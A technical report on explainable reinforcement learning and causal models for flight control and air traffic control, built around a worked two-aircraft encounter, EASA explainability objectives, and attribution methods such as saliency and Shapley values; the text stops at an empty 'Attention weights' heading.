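# Causal Models and Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Flight

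## Reinforcement learning, causal models and explanation: what the reader needs first

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make the actions of a trained system understandable to people. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network. Engineers have used such policies to fly fighter aircraft and racing drones, and researchers use them in simulation to steer airliners past each other.

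Nobody can tell why a network chose an action by reading its weights, and a small network is hardly easier to interpret than a large one. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose policy has three layers of 64 neurons, small enough to run 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller. Even so, there are more than 8,000 unlabelled weights between those layers (2 × 64 × 64).

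This report covers causal models because asking why something happened means asking about its causes. A causal model is a set of equations, each giving one quantity as a function of its direct causes. An analyst can use it to calculate what would follow if one of those quantities changed.

### Two aircraft on opposite headings

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level and speed on opposite headings, 40 nautical miles (NM) apart along track. The policy controls one, the "own aircraft", and the other is the intruder, whose track lies 2 NM to the left of the own aircraft's. If neither turns, they will pass 2 NM apart, which is a loss of separation if the required minimum is 5 NM. Suppose the own aircraft instead turns right at once by an angle θ and then holds its new heading.

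Put the own aircraft at the origin flying north, and the intruder at (−2, 40) flying south, both at speed v. After the turn the own aircraft has velocity v(sin θ, cos θ), so relative to it the intruder moves at

−v(sin θ, 1 + cos θ) = −2v·cos(θ/2) · (sin(θ/2), cos(θ/2)).

This is a straight line tilted by θ/2, and the miss distance is the perpendicular distance from the origin to that line:

d = 2·cos(θ/2) + 40·sin(θ/2).

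| Action | Miss distance | At least 5 NM? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold heading | 2.0 NM | no |
| 5° right | 3.7 NM | no |
| 10° right | 5.5 NM | yes |
| 15° right | 7.2 NM | yes |
| 10° left | 1.5 NM | no |

For a left turn, θ is negative. At 10° left the formula gives −1.5, where the minus sign means the intruder passes on the other side. A left turn of about 5.7° would put the two aircraft on a collision course. Achieving 5 NM of separation takes a right turn of at least about 8.6° or a left turn of at least about 20°. Speed cancels out of the formula, but the result still depends on distance. At a gap of 20 NM instead of 40, the same 10° right turn gives only 3.7 NM. The formula leaves out wind, the seconds an aircraft needs to roll into a turn, and any response by the intruder.

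### State, action, reward, policy and Q-value

RL treats an encounter like this one as a loop. At each step the system observes the *state* and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, and the aircraft and traffic move on to a new state. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) worked with NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, to build this loop in a simulator. Each step lasts six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK. The state for their two-aircraft problem includes the turn needed to point an aircraft at each of the next two points on its route, its distance from the route's centreline and the time since the last instruction. It also includes the relative bearing and distance between the two aircraft. The policy has five actions, including small heading changes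 and "no action". Its inputs contain no information about thunderstorms, so it cannot have turned an aircraft because of one.

The state must contain everything that affects the next state, a condition called the Markov property. The positions of two aircraft would not satisfy it, because predicting where they will be in six seconds also requires their headings and speeds.

Designers write the reward. For the encounter above, let it be −100 for a loss of separation and −1 for each instruction, because every instruction takes up radio time and the crew's attention. (The numbers are invented, but penalties of both sorts are common.) A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. At 480 knots each, the two aircraft would come within 5 NM after about 22 radar updates, each of which is one step. The −100 is then discounted to about −80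 with γ = 0.99 and about −10 with γ = 0.9. Setting γ low in the training script may well produce a policy that turns late.

The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the system expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

An action's value depends partly on what the policy does afterwards. With γ = 1, turning 10° right now scores −1, for one instruction and no loss of separation. Holding also scores −1, rather than −100, if the policy would turn 10° right at the next update. The gap will have shrunk to 38.4 NM by then, but the aircraft will still pass 5.3 NM apart. Waiting lowers the score only after some 20 seconds, when the gap falls below 34.5 NM and a 10° turn no longer gives 5 NM of separation.

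A controller would not accept that reasoning. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft 5 NM apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically even if no further instruction follows. By that standard, holding is already a mistake at 40 NM. In their action-stacking work, Carvell and colleagues criticise an earlier RL controller because its reward penalised only actual losses of separation, which leaves room for decisions that practitioners would judge extremely unsafe.

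Nor are Q-values always there to read. Q-learning, one of the methods that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, estimates them directly and corrects each estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α is the size of the correction. The simulated air traffic policies came from a different method, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a policy alongside an estimate V(s) of the total reward to come from state s, and it produces no score for the actions that the policy did not take. An engineer who wants those scores has to simulate one step of each action and add γV(s′) to the reward.

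### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A *structural causal model* (SCM), as Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it, has four parts: the variables of interest, a set of outside influences that are generally unobservable, one equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. For the encounter, write A for the sideways offset of the intruder's track, L for the gap along track and D for the miss distance. Traffic fixes A and L. The other two equations are

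θ = π(A, L)

D = |A·cos(θ/2) + L·sin(θ/2)| + U,

where π is the policy and U collects whatever the geometry leaves out, such as wind or a slow response from the crew. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*. Here A and L each have an arrow to θ and another to D, and θ has an arrow to D.

An *intervention*, written do(θ = 10°), sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the policy's equation for θ with the constant 10°. The result can differ a good deal from what an analyst finds by selecting the flights on which θ happened to be 10°. For example, a log might contain only encounters that begin at 40 NM with an offset of either 2 NM or 8 NM to the left. The policy turns 10° right when the offset is 2 NM and holds when it is 8 NM. Flights that turned passed at 5.5 NM and flights that held passed at 8.0 NM, so turning appears to reduce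 separation by 2.5 NM. Under intervention, however, the turn adds about 3.5 NM in both groups, from 2.0 to 5.5 and from 8.0 to 11.5. The offset is a *confounder* because it affects both the turn and the miss distance.

Deng and colleagues worry most about unrecorded confounders. These are a serious problem with a human controller, who may have acted on something heard over the radio. They are less of a problem with a policy, because a log of its complete inputs contains every cause of its choice, except the random draw if the policy outputs probabilities instead of a single action. But a policy without that randomness always takes the same action in the same state, so the log will never contain a tight encounter in which the aircraft held. The outcome of holding, which is needed for comparison, has to come from a simulator or from equations.

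A *counterfactual* concerns one particular case, such as whether these two aircraft would have lost separation, on this flight and in this wind, if the own aircraft had held its heading. The calculation keeps the U of that flight and changes only the turn. Deng and colleagues place correlation, intervention and counterfactual on three rungs of a ladder, each requiring more knowledge than the one below it. Nobody can fly the same encounter twice, and Deng and colleagues note that data on counterfactuals are generally impossible to collect.

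### Two meanings of "why"

The question "Why did the policy choose a right turn?" is about the network, whose inputs engineers can set freely. For example, they can move the intruder's track from 2 NM left to 2 NM right, keep every other input the same, and see whether the output changes. They can repeat this test on the ground as often as they like.

"Why was the right turn a good choice?" is a question about the aircraft and the traffic. Nobody can return them to their earlier state afterwards, so the answer depends on a model of flight, and any error in the model carries over into the answer.

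People often confuse these two questions, and the same sentence can answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. Suppose that every intruder in training passed on the left, and the policy learned to turn 10° right for any opposite-direction aircraft, wherever its track lay. In the encounter above, the aircraft would then pass 5.5 NM apart. An analyst writes that the aircraft turned right because the intruder's track was on the left. This is a fair account of the traffic, since turning 10° left would have given 1.5 NM, but it is wrong about the network, because the offset did not affect its output. If the intruder's track were 2 NM to the right instead, the policy would still turn right, and the aircraft would pass 1.5 NM apart.

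The word "counterfactual" can be confusing because it has two meanings here. In explainable RL, a "counterfactual explanation", as Saulières describes it, identifies which part of the input would have to change for the policy's output to change. That is a fact about the network, and an engineer can establish it without a model of the aircraft. A counterfactual in an SCM concerns what would have happened in flight if something had been different.

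### Readable policies and explanations after training

People can read some policies directly, such as "If the projected miss distance is under 5 NM, turn 10° away from the intruder's track." An engineer can check this rule against an encounter by hand. Researchers call this transparency *intrinsic*. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training and leaves the original network unchanged. It may be an attribution, which scores each input for its contribution to an output, or a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the policy. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy outright and 34 that fit a surrogate. Unlike a readable policy, a surrogate does not fly the aircraft, so its output may differ from the network's in a critical encounter.

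Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as this right turn at 40 NM. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, for instance with a map of the offsets and gaps at which it turns left, turns right or holds. For the policy that always turns right, a local explanation could be accurate but not reveal the mirror-image case, which would be obvious on the map. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a sequence of decisions, which suits an encounter that unfolds over many radar updates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead sorts explanations by whether they are for the people who use the system or for the engineers, authorities and investigators who examine it.

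### Where learned policies fly now

Combat aircraft are the most conspicuous cases. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, a software agent from the German company Helsing, took control of a Saab Gripen E in tests of air combat beyond visual range over the Baltic. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* attributes the agent's behaviour to RL and notes that a safety pilot was on board. Saab (2025) says that Centaur flew against a real Gripen D on 3 June, and that the testers varied starting distances and speeds and cut off data from the command system to see how the agent responded.

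Saab has since disclosed its own agents. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), the company has tested them on the Gripen E for around two years and has set up an "academy" that trains RL agents at scale. At a press briefing, its head of advanced programmes, Peter Nilsson, called the agents ready for operational deployment and thought the Swedish forces might absorb them within "months, or single digits of years", though this is the manufacturer's own judgement. The aircraft's design limits what such an agent can affect, because it separates mission software from flight-critical functions.

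*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research, made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights during tests in April 2026. The agent used a real infrared sensor, and the target was a live T-38 jet. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) calls the software an "AI agent", a term that covers more than RL, so these flights are weaker evidence about learned policies than the Centaur flights are.

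The evidence from drones is better documented. The *MonoRace* network, trained with RL in simulation, sends commands straight to the motors. In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The most reliable of the team's networks succeeded on 88.4% of 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times closely matched real ones but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator modelled vision-system errors poorly. A simulator can therefore be reliable for one causal question about an aircraft but not for another. *SkyDreamer* (2025), described as interpretable in its title, goes further by mapping processed camera images directly to motor commands on the same type of drone.

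Fixed-wing flight has been more difficult. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tests in which a small interceptor had trouble keeping a moving target in its camera's view, and the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the perception was at fault. They removed perception from the problem by replacing the real target with a virtual one, which is an intervention in the causal sense. The policy then intercepted virtual targets in real flight, although it oscillated the rudder heavily, as it had in simulation.

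RL for air traffic control is much further from use. The policies in the action-stacking experiments handle one or two simulated aircraft in an artificial sector. In their account of the human-in-the-loop trials, Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operational control rooms automates the controller's decisions; existing tools predict conflicts, and controllers choose what to do. Neither of the two prototype agents that NATS instructors assessed in those trials was an RL policy. One follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other uses an optimisation algorithm to search for good trajectories.

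## Deciding what must be explained, to whom and how fast

An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a controller who has 20 seconds to act. Before choosing a method, a development team should therefore list who will need explanations, what each person will ask, and how long each can wait for an answer.

In Europe, the starting point is Issue 2 of the Concept Paper on AI (EASA, March 2024). It consists largely of numbered objectives, each stating what an applicant (usually the company seeking approval) should do. Many come with suggested ways to meet them, called "anticipated means of compliance". The objectives on explanation have numbers beginning with EXP.

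Issue 2 does not formally cover RL policies, because EASA limits it to supervised and unsupervised learning and to systems that a person can overrule at any time. *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026) announces a proposed Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August 2026. Issue 2 is still worth using because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* makes it the basis for a rulemaking task, and because a controller will ask much the same questions however engineers trained the network. Issue 2's main gap is the reward. A supervised network learns from labelled examples that an expert can inspect, whereas an RL policy's behaviour may come from how designers weighted the reward.

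### Engineers, authorities and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an application produces its results. Developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators want a detailed view of the system's inner workings so they can causally connect inputs to outputs, find where the model performs poorly, and detect bias in the model or its data. Pilots and controllers have more practical aims. They want to understand a decision, anticipate the next one and know how far to trust the system.

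The procedure has three objectives for everyone except the end users. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists these people with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. EXP-02 requires a description of what each person needs. This should cover at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of leftover bias, and the absence of unintended behaviour. EXP-03 requires the applicant to identify and document methods that meet those needs.

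The wording of EXP-02 matters in practice. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of one output, and applicants must make clear which they are offering. The policy discussed earlier turns 10° right for every opposite-direction aircraft, whichever side the intruder's track is on. An engineer could correctly explain a hundred left-hand encounters, one at a time, without noticing this unintended behaviour. Only an explanation of the whole policy, such as a map of its actions across offsets and gaps, would reliably expose it.

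EXP-03 is less helpful. Its suggested methods come from a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean, and most of them suit networks that process images. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the pixels that influenced an output. An engineer whose policy receives bearings and distances has to find other methods. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques.

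A good explanation also cannot make up for missing evidence of performance. EASA considers explainability impractical without "learning assurance", the planned work of showing that errors in the training process have been found and corrected. Investigators also need the system to have recorded its inputs and outputs, which EXP-09 covers.

### Pilots and controllers

For end users, EASA proposes five attributes of an explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The applicant first describes, under EXP-10, the need for explanation for every output that matters to the user's task. "No action" is also an output. A policy that takes no action at 40 NM because it would turn the aircraft at the next radar update displays nothing, and a controller watching two aircraft converge will want to know whether the system has detected the conflict.

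EXP-11 covers understandability. Users should be able to perceive the explanation correctly, make sense of it within their task and act on it. A list of Q-values would not meet this standard in a control room.

To be relevant under EXP-12, an explanation must let the receiver judge whether the decision was appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include the goal of the action, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, the sources of its data, and the assumptions behind its training. It might also describe the system's usual reasoning, either as a causal relationship or as the weight given to each factor. Weights may show what drove the output, but they can't replace a causal description for a controller who needs to know what a turn will do before accepting it.

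EXP-13 concerns how much detail an explanation should include, which depends on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. Too much detail takes up the user's attention, while too little leaves them guessing. Where the system allows customisation, EXP-14 would let users choose the level of detail. Designers can also set a default or have the system adapt to the situation. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while wary users may ask for more. This is plausible, but using it as a design rule is risky because trusting users, who are the most likely to overlook an error, would receive the least information for spotting it.

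Timeliness covers when an explanation appears (EXP-15) and whether the user can request more (EXP-16). Some explanation can come before the flight, because what users learn in training about a system's behaviour helps them interpret its actions later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During operation, the crew should receive information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. For instance, if a system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because aircraft performance will change.

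EASA's advice on when to explain is hard to apply to conflict resolution. EASA advises that the more tactical and short-term a piece of information is, the more it belongs before the action. It also says that users gain nothing from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and that the explanation can wait until afterwards. An avoiding turn is both tactical and time-critical. Issue 2 gives no figure for how many seconds must remain for a message to be worth showing, so the applicant has to decide.

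Validity receives the least guidance, although everything else on the list depends on it. Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, but the text is a single sentence and suggests no means of compliance. A clear, short and timely message could satisfy the rest of the list and still misdescribe the network. User trust doesn't show that an explanation is valid, because people can trust a wrong explanation, and a correct one may rightly lower their trust, as EASA notes of a message reporting a malfunction.

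### How the need changes with autonomy

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they take from the user. The table applies EASA's levels to the two-aircraft encounter, with invented examples in the middle column.

| Level | What the system might do | What the controller needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Predict that the aircraft will pass 2 NM apart | Nothing beyond existing display requirements |
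| 1B | Recommend a turn of 10° right | Enough to accept or reject the advice |
| 2A | Send the turn, while the controller can check each decision and stop it | What it is doing and why |
| 2B | Resolve some conflicts itself and reallocate tasks with the controller | Reasons the controller can discuss and dispute |
| 3A | Run the sector and alert a supervisor when necessary | Enough to decide whether to override it |
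| 3B | Run the sector with nobody supervising | Nothing, because there is no end user |

A Level 1A system presents information much as existing equipment does. Controllers still detect the conflict, choose the turn and issue it, so the established display rules are enough. At Level 1B, they have to judge a choice the system has made. At Level 2, the system also begins to act on its choices, and EASA expects users to become less aware of the logic behind them. At Level 2B, users must be able to challenge that logic, because they share a goal with the system but may disagree with it about how to reach that goal.

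At Level 3B the need for operational explanations disappears, but engineers, authorities and investigators still need explanations. EASA anticipates development and post-operations explainability at every level from 1 to 3, and the amount depends mainly on how critical the system is. Such explainability is arguably more important when there is no user. After a loss of separation today, an investigator can ask the controller what happened. In a sector without a controller, the network and its records may be the only evidence of how the decision was made.

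Applicants cannot avoid these duties by understating what a system can do, because EASA has them classify it by its highest capability and assume the higher level if in doubt. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a more recent account, adds a Level 0 for automated information processing with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions. It also restates the principle that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

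### One policy, three sets of questions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of work by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, NATS and the University of Exeter. It describes a policy trained with PPO that has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,320 parameters. In the study's hypothetical scenario, the policy advises a controller on live traffic in one sector of the London Area Control Centre. The controller can accept, change or override each recommendation, and only the controller speaks to pilots.

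The live trial is hypothetical, described in the case study as a "plausible near-future scenario", and the policy is still in simulation. It is unclear whether the policy has passed the assessment adapted from NATS's basic training for controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* states that it has, but then asks whether an RL agent should take that assessment at all, and the agents assessed in the published trials by Carvell and colleagues used rules and optimisation. It seems safest to treat the reported pass as part of the scenario.

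Controllers in the scenario want to know why the policy chose this aircraft, this moment and this size of turn. They need answers in the language of the UK's manual for air traffic services, because they must turn any advice they accept into a radio instruction. Developers want to know which parts of the reward dominated, how much future reward the system predicted and where the policy was uncertain. The regulator wants evidence that connects the policy's behaviour to established standards of competence. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* suggests that these audiences may need entirely different methods.

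When an aircraft makes a needlessly sharp turn, the controller, developer and regulator need different explanations. The controller needs to know whether a gentler turn would keep the aircraft apart. The developer may find nothing unusual in the encounter because the cause lies in the reward, which combines keeping to the route's centreline, maintaining separation and avoiding excessive instructions. The developer can see how these goals were traded off by using *reward decomposition*, which learns a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. The regulator needs to know how often such turns occur and whether the reward weights behind them are acceptable.

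The project is still investigating which methods to use. One candidate is to monitor the value estimate V(s), because a sudden drop might signal trouble. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that a low value indicates only lower expected reward, and that somebody would have to establish how this relates to safety. With the worked example's reward and no discounting, five aircraft that each need one harmless turn lower the value by 5, as does a 5% chance of losing separation, which carries a reward of −100. A controller watching only this number therefore could not tell a busy sector from a dangerous one.

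Another candidate is the contrastive message. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* gives an example in which the policy turned aircraft A left because aircraft B was closing from the right, and would not have turned it had B been 5 NM further away. This resembles how controllers discuss traffic, but "further away" can be ambiguous. In the opposite-heading encounter, moving the intruder 5 NM back along its track leaves the conflict in place, since the aircraft would still pass 2 NM apart, while moving its track 3 NM further to the left removes the conflict. The message also omits what a right turn would have done, so the reader learns what would have changed the decision but not why the policy didn't turn A right.

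### Two explanations of the same turn

The time available for an explanation can be worked out from the encounter. A 10° right turn gives 5 NM of separation only if it starts within about 20 seconds. Suppose that speaking the instruction, hearing the pilot read it back and starting the turn take 13 seconds. The controller then has about seven seconds to read the message, check other traffic and decide. Two seconds for reading seems a reasonable share, though this is an illustration and not an EASA requirement. The message might be:

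> Right 10°: 5.5 NM. Hold: 2.0. Left 10°: 1.5.

A computer can produce this display from the geometry alone, so it contains no information about the network and would be just as accurate for the faulty policy that always turns right. It is still useful. If the intruder's track were 2 NM to the right and the policy again recommended a right turn, the display would read "Right 10°: 1.5 NM. Hold: 2.0. Left 10°: 5.5", and the controller could reject the advice without knowing why the policy gave it. A message such as "Right 10°: opposite traffic ahead" might describe the policy more faithfully, but the controller could not use it to catch the error.

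The numbers are only as accurate as the aircraft positions used to calculate them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* raises the possibility of a radar gap that neither the system nor the controller notices. The aircraft close at 16 NM a minute, so if the positions were a minute old, the aircraft would actually be 24 NM apart. The recommended turn would then give 4.1 NM of separation instead of 5.5. The display should show the age of its data or withhold the message when the data are too old.

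After the flight there is time to examine the network itself. For the faulty policy, the explanation might read:

With the intruder 40 NM ahead and its track 2 NM to the left, the policy recommended 10° right. The aircraft began turning 18 seconds later and passed the intruder at 5.1 NM. Three more seconds of delay would have reduced that distance to just under 5 NM, and without a turn it would have been 2.0 NM. Engineers then re-ran the policy with the intruder's track 2 NM to the right and all other inputs unchanged. It again recommended 10° right, which would have brought the aircraft within 1.5 NM of each other, so the intruder's side did not affect the direction of the turn in this encounter. Every intruder in training had passed on the left, which probably accounts for the fault.

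The engineers found a dangerous policy in an encounter where the controller saw a successful turn. Their last sentence is still a hypothesis, and to confirm it they would have to retrain the policy with intruders on both sides and see whether the fault disappeared.

The table below matches the main questions to methods. The times are estimates for an encounter like this one.

| Question | Method | Audience | Time available |
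|---|---|---|---|
| Why not the other turn? | Predicted outcome of each action, from geometry or a causal model | Controller or pilot | About two seconds |
| What would have changed it? | Search for the smallest input change that alters the output | Controller, on request; engineers | A quiet minute; hours |
| What did it react to? | Attribution, or changing one input at a time | Engineers and authorities | Hours or days |
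| Which goal did it favour? | Reward decomposition | Engineers and authorities | Hours or days |
| What does it usually do? | Readable policy, surrogate or map of its actions | Authorities; controllers in training | Weeks, before operation |
| What caused the failure? | Replay of recorded inputs, then interventions in a simulator or causal model | Investigators and engineers | Weeks or months |

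## Attributing a decision to the inputs that drove it

An engineer can find out what a policy reacted to by changing one input and watching the output, as in the test that moved the intruder's track from left to right. This becomes laborious with many inputs, and it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Attribution methods systematically score each input's influence on the decision.

The engineer first has to choose whether the attribution scores should explain an action, the probability of an action, a Q-value or the value estimate V(s). Most methods also need a baseline input for comparison. The explanation "the aircraft turned because the intruder was 2 NM to the left" makes sense only relative to another position the intruder might have had.

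### Gradient saliency

The cheapest method takes the derivative of the output f with respect to each input sᵢ:

saliencyᵢ = |∂f/∂sᵢ|.

The gradient of the network's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, which training already uses, so software can repeat the calculation at every step of a flight.

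In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) used it on a simulated aircraft crossing a 40 × 40 NM grid from (20, 39) to (20, 0). A no-fly zone with a radius of 5 NM is centred at (20, 20). At each step the policy turns the aircraft 5° left, holds its heading or turns it 5° right. The network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It outputs one Q-value per action, and Mehmeti and colleagues took the gradient of the largest.

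Mehmeti and colleagues followed the scores through one flight of about 315 steps, in which the aircraft avoided the zone and reached the target. For the first 140 steps, both the zone and the target had substantial scores. The scores for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the boundary, and then the distance to the target became the dominant input. They concluded that the policy had shifted its priority from safety to the goal. The scores do not establish this, although a controller would find the account natural, because they explain a Q-value rather than a choice and because the zone never moved.

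Gradients also depend on units. If an engineer supplies heading in radians instead of degrees and rescales the network's weights to match, the policy behaves exactly as before, but the gradient for heading is about 57 times larger. Multiplying each gradient by the input's normal range makes the scores easier to compare.

A more basic weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current input. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and attributes none of the rise to x, which alone produced it. *Integrated gradients* corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path from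 the baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance between them. Here the average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which matches the rise in output. This typically takes about 50 gradient calculations instead of one.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In attribution, the participants are the n inputs, which form the set F. Write v(C) for the expected output when only the inputs in the subset C are known. The score of input i is

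φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i becomes known. The first is a weight, chosen so that the total equals the average of that change over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose that the intruder's offset is either 2 or 8 NM to the left, the gap is either 40 or 80 NM, and all four combinations are equally common. The policy turns 10° right at an offset of 2 NM and a gap of 40 NM. At the same offset and 80 NM it turns only 5° right, which is enough to pass at 5.5 NM. It holds when the offset is 8 NM. To explain the 10° turn, the engineer needs four averages:

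| Known inputs | Average right turn |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.75° |
| Offset is 2 NM | 7.5° |
| Gap is 40 NM | 5° |
| Both | 10° |

Revealing the offset first adds 3.75°, and revealing it second adds 5°, so its score is the average, 4.375°. The gap adds 1.25° when revealed first and 2.5° when revealed second, so its score is 1.875°. The two scores add up to 6.25°, which is how much this turn exceeds the average turn, and the offset accounts for 70% of that difference.

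The scores depend on the traffic used for comparison, even when the policy and the encounter stay the same. If every encounter in the log had an offset of 2 NM, the average turn would be 7.5°, the offset would score zero and the gap would score 2.5°.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend Shapley's original proof to policies. They show that these scores are the only ones that meet four conditions:

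- The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.
- If one output is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same score.
- An input that never makes a difference scores zero.

Despite this uniqueness, the scores depend on what the engineer assumes the policy would do with some inputs missing. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a car turns right at a junction after receiving the direction and distance on a road sign. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction scores 0.5 and the distance scores zero. If either piece of information would be enough, each scores 0.25, even though the car makes the same turn when it has both.

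Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Six inputs have 64 subsets and 20 inputs have more than a million, and each subset needs an average over many states. Engineers therefore use approximations, most of them from a family called SHAP. Saulières found two in work on RL: Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and works with any model, and DeepSHAP, which is specific to neural networks and passes scores backwards through the layers. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network to predict the scores for any state. This network can keep learning as the policy changes, but its errors need checking.

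### Shapley values on a drone and a business jet

He et al. applied DeepSHAP to a drone that flies to a goal 70 m away while avoiding randomly placed stones. Its network receives a depth image and six numbers describing the drone's position and motion, and commands forward speed, climb rate and turn rate. They scored the visual features that the network extracts from the image, rather than individual pixels, then used those scores to weight a heat map. Their baseline was a stationary drone just after take-off, facing the goal with no obstacle in view, for which the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 m/s.

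At one step, the software described the action as "slow down, climb and turn right". The visual features had the highest scores, and the heat map highlighted the edge of a stone. At the start of the flight, the software reported "slow down, keep altitude and turn right" and attributed this to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. "Slow down" here means slower than the baseline command of 3.71 m/s, since a drone that has just taken off is already moving slowly. A user who did not know the baseline would probably misread the message.

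Across 20 flights and 2,858 steps, the angle to the goal was also the most important input for turn rate, as it should be. The policy reached the goal in only about 75% of simulated flights. A retrained version flew a real drone around a tree at up to 1 m/s, but its commands oscillated, which they had not done in simulation. He et al. acknowledge that some of the explanations made no sense, and that attribution doesn't show how a network combines its inputs.

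Plotting the scores can show more than ranking them. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study on industrial compressed air, uses gradients and SHAP together and examines the SHAP scores in three ways. Averages show which inputs matter overall, a breakdown of one decision helps with debugging, and a scatter plot of score against input value shows whether the controller has learned a physically plausible relationship.

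de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, made such plots for a controller that keeps learning in flight, using a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation. The policy has one hidden layer of ten neurons. In two tests it followed an oscillating pitch-rate command at 56 and 58 m/s, just above the stall speed of about 55 m/s. In another it followed a roll-rate command while holding 13° of sideslip, close to the most the rudder could sustain. Aerodynamic forces are strongly non-linear in these conditions, so the two researchers were surprised that the scores lay almost on straight lines. Each control surface seemed to move by little more than a weighted sum of the inputs.

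They checked this by building a linear controller from the fitted lines, giving it the recorded states and comparing its commands with the real ones. The aileron and rudder commands matched closely, but the elevator commands did not. In the slower pitch test, the rebuilt controller missed a second oscillation entirely. SHAP assumes a fixed network, but the original controller was still learning. Its weights varied by less than 10% of the largest weight during the period analysed, but that was enough to change its behaviour.

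de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen then divided the faster pitch test into ten segments and one elevator cycle of the slower test into six. The slopes changed from segment to segment, and the rebuilt commands came closer to the real ones. They concluded that the controller continually adjusts a nearly linear law and becomes noticeably non-linear only during stall and recovery. That may be right, but almost any curve looks straight in short enough pieces. Predicting commands from a stretch of flight left out of the fit would be a stronger test.

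The scores also pointed to a possible flaw in the reward, which penalises errors in roll rate and sideslip but not yaw rate. Some of the controller's responses to yaw rate looked destabilising, and the yaw rate did drift slowly upwards during the sideslip test.

### Attention weights

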